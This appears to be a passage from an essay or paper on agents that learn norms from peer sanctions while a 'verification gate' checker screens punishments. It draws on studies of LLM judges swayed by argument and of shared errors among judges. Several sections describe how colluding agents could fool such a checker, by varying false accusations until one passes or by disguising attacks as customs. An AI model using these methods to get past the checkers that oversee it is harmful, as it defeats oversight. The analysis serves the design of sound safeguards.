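If the checker reads the accusers' reasons, those reasons may persuade it to give a wrong verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight language models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. When the first answer was correct, a formal challenge that gave only a different answer made the models switch 16.4 per cent of the time. Adding a full line of reasoning for the wrong answer raised this to 45.2 per cent. A casual "The answer should be C" made them switch most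 often, 75.7 per cent of the time. When the models instead compared the original answer and the reasoned challenge side by side, they rejected the correct one about 31 per cent of the time. The checker should therefore see the charge and A's account together, and the accusers should not be able to argue with its verdict afterwards.

The better advocate has an advantage even when a judge compares both arguments side by side. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 model set-ups decide 15 court cases on which human appeal judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments for randomly assigned sides. The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive in 63 to over 90 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. Disputes over a catch limit should be much less open to persuasion, but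 if the norm is vague and A argues less well than its accusers, A will probably lose more often than it should.

A designer could hide the accusers' reasons from the checker, but this would also hide useful reasons, such as "boats stay out of the northern bay during spawning". Suttle and Lillis note the same tension for human judges, who should be open to argument without simply siding with the best advocate. A checker can also be hard to persuade because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The set-up least affected by the gap between the strongest and weakest advocates was a small model with minimal reasoning.

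### Twenty accusations

Rare errors become likely if accusers can keep trying. Suppose the checker wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false accusations, and its errors are independent. The probability that at least one of 20 false accusations gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. The seven can file that many in three rounds. If the checker examines seven reports about the same catch separately, the chance of a false confirmation in a single round is already 30 per cent.

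Independence is a poor assumption here, because a checker that misreads the limit once will probably misread it again. At the other extreme, it gives the same verdict on all 20 accusations:

| | Independent errors | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 20 passes | 64% | 5% |
| Average number that pass | 1 | 1 |
| Average number that pass when any do | 1.6 | 20 |

A can usually recover from one or two false lessons. If A uses the running average from the lake, one confirmed round of fines lowers its approval of small catches only slightly, but eleven in a row make it switch to larger catches. A checker that always repeats its mistakes does far more damage when it fails, although it fails less often.

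Colluders can exploit both patterns by varying their accusations until the checker accepts one, then repeating it. The checker's error rate on ordinary reports may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs against people searching for its weaknesses.

One remedy is for the checker to examine each catch only once, however many peers report it. This reduces the seven's chance of getting a false report accepted from 30 per cent per round to 5 per cent. But honest peers then can't appeal when the checker rejects a true report. A compromise is to allow a second check only if someone presents new evidence.

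Another remedy is to penalise accusers for rejected reports. If the checker accepts 5 per cent of false reports, colluders average 19 rejections before their first success. If it confirms 90 per cent of true reports, honest peers average one rejection for every nine successes. A modest penalty therefore affects colluders much more than honest peers, though it may discourage honest peers from reporting doubtful cases. It also stops working once colluders find an accusation that passes every time.

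The designer can also require two of three checkers to confirm a violation. If each has the error rates above, the gate admits 0.7 per cent of false punishments, instead of 5 with a single checker, and rejects 2.8 per cent of true ones, instead of 10. This improvement depends on the checkers making their mistakes independently.

### How independent are second opinions?

Language models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err on the same cases. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much evidence as

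n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these ten judges, that is 3.5.

Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were also more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Suppose two of A's checkers each wrongly confirm 5 per cent of false punishments, and their errors are as closely correlated. The chance that both confirm the same false punishment is then

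0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.029

or 2.9 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if they were independent. The second checker removes less than half of the false confirmations.

A second checker from another company may still share the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models shared with each other. In both studies, more accurate models shared more errors. A different type of judge may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised decision model.

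Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to a panel of six leading models, which doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only 66 per cent of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges (91.5 against 93.3 per cent). On a second dataset, where the strongest judges were less reliable, the mixed panel did better (71.3 against 68.0 per cent). The choice of panel therefore has to rest on cases with known answers, which can also expose errors that the judges share. Where ordinary code can count the fish, it avoids the problem of interpretation.

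The overlap matters most if the checker runs on the same model as A. Suppose each misjudges 5 per cent of acts, again with a correlation of 0.56. Among the acts that A misjudges, the checker is wrong in

0.05 + 0.56 × 0.95 = 0.58

or 58 per cent of cases. If A wrongly suspects that it broke a norm, the checker will often agree and confirm the false punishment. If A breaks a norm without noticing, the checker will often miss the violation too and reject the honest peers who point it out. A 5 per cent error rate overall can thus hide a much higher one on the mistakes that A can't find by itself.

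### When the norm itself is the problem

Now suppose the checker never makes a mistake, but the lake changes. The stock grows by only 200 fish per round instead of 300, so the ten boats can take only 20 each without shrinking it. One boat notices, cuts its catch to 20 and fines the others for taking 30. Each of the other nine has a verification gate, which rejects the fine because the announced limit is still 30. The ten boats together take 290 fish per round, and a stock of 2,000 runs out within 23 rounds. The fines are wrong under the operator's stated limit, but they enforce the limit the operator would presumably set if it knew about the change.

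A community may also ignore the authority whose norm the checker applies. *Normative Modules* tests this in a simulated farming village. A chieftain keeps telling everyone to harvest apples, but the villagers are all programmed to pick another fruit and criticise anyone who picks apples. A newcomer that runs on GPT-4 is given only the instruction to "be a good citizen" and the information that the village does best when everyone harvests the same crop. The majority's criticism is therefore better evidence of what the newcomer should pick than the chieftain's instruction.

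With one villager criticising it, the newcomer still picked apples, and did so more often when there were more types of fruit to choose from. With five villagers, the experimenters report that apple-picking was "effectively eliminated". A baseline agent, which lacked the component for learning which authority counts, went on picking many apples. In a second experiment, several chieftains gave orders, but the villagers obeyed only the one who called for apples. The newcomer with the component then picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the baseline agent often failed to settle on them. These experiments used three runs per setting, and real villagers would be less consistent than scripted ones.

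A gate that took the chieftain's orders as its reference norm would have rejected all the criticism in the first experiment, and the newcomer would have picked apples like the baseline agent. In the second experiment, the gate would have worked if its designer had chosen the right chieftain. The designer of a gate has to know whose norm to use, whereas the newcomer learned this from the villagers.

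### A norm nobody states

Some norms are not written down. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model in a group with two others that were answering exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary, so the newcomer could not know them from its training.

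A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions rarely learned the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. It did better with a separate module that studied the transcripts and edited its messages to fit the group. Messages followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time when the module used Gemma 4 31B, but 34.5 per cent when it used GPT-5 nano. Success also varied by norm: messages included a tick symbol 79.0 per cent of the time when one norm required it, but used the word "true" exactly twice only 5.9 per cent of the time when another norm required it.

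A gate would make this task impossible if its reference norm didn't cover smileys, because it would reject every refusal as groundless. But the newcomer would also have trouble without a gate. When the established agents had personal habits that nobody enforced, the models copied those too. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the module inferred that messages also needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the module inferred only that messages needed the word "velmish".

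Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents longer habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so copying them left less room for anything else. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying and used up the word limit. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook a shared habit for the norm in NormGym. It may be better at telling the two apart, but it also had clearer evidence, because every violation produced a visible red X. Together, the two results suggest that a capable model can separate norms from habits when sanctions are clear, but they don't show that it can when the only sanction is silence.

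### Does a gate freeze an agent's standards?

A gate confirms violations only of norms it already contains. Punishment can therefore teach A to follow those norms more reliably, but it can't teach A a new norm or show that an old one has changed. Wynn and colleagues object to training models towards fixed targets for alignment, because human norms change quickly and differ between groups. Their objection applies even more strongly to a gate, because it discards the reactions that would reveal a change.

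A defender of the gate could reply that it is meant to do this. A ignores the seven for the same reason it would ignore honest reformers, and it can't tell from feedback alone which group it is facing. Any method that lets norms change without letting the seven change them has to rely on something besides feedback.

The designer could have the checker protect only a core of norms, such as the catch limit, and let A learn everything else from its peers. A could then learn the smiley norm without the checker blocking it. But outside the core, a majority could still teach A to shun an honest boat. Colluders could also disguise an attack on the core as a harmless custom, for example by punishing any boat that returns with a half-empty hold. A needs a rule that the core takes priority and a checker that detects when a custom conflicts with it. The core is easiest to protect if it contains only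 precise norms, but that would exclude broad duties such as fairness.

A could also hold new norms provisionally. If peers punish something that the reference norm doesn't mention, A can follow the apparent norm within that group without updating its weights. To tell norms from habits, A could drop one behaviour at a time and see whether the group objects. Four tests would be enough in the lightning example, though one of them would break the real norm. Such tests show only what a group enforces, and the seven would pass them easily. A should therefore find the norm in other groups unconnected to the first, or ask the operator, before adopting it permanently.

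This takes time, and A may have to relearn a good custom in each new group. It also doesn't help with an outdated limit, because the reference norm explicitly allows catches of 30.

For that, someone has to revise the reference norm. The operator could regularly review the punishments that the gates rejected. In *Improving Labeling Consistency*, people similarly write the definitions and resolve disagreements between models, but don't label each conversation themselves. The operator has to check the lake as well as count the rejected fines, since 700 rejected fines for small catches could come from a pact or from honest peers on a lake that has changed. If growth has fallen to 200 fish per round, the operator can lower the limit to 20, and the gates will admit the fines they used to reject.

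This makes A depend on the operator's speed and honesty. A review every 50 rounds would come too late for a stock that runs out in 23 rounds. The seven could also stop fining A and instead lobby the operator for a limit of 50. If they succeeded, the new limit would mislead every gated boat. The operator can make this harder by publishing its reasons and letting others challenge a change before it takes effect, but that also delays urgent changes. Many customs have no operator, so an agent could hold them only provisionally.
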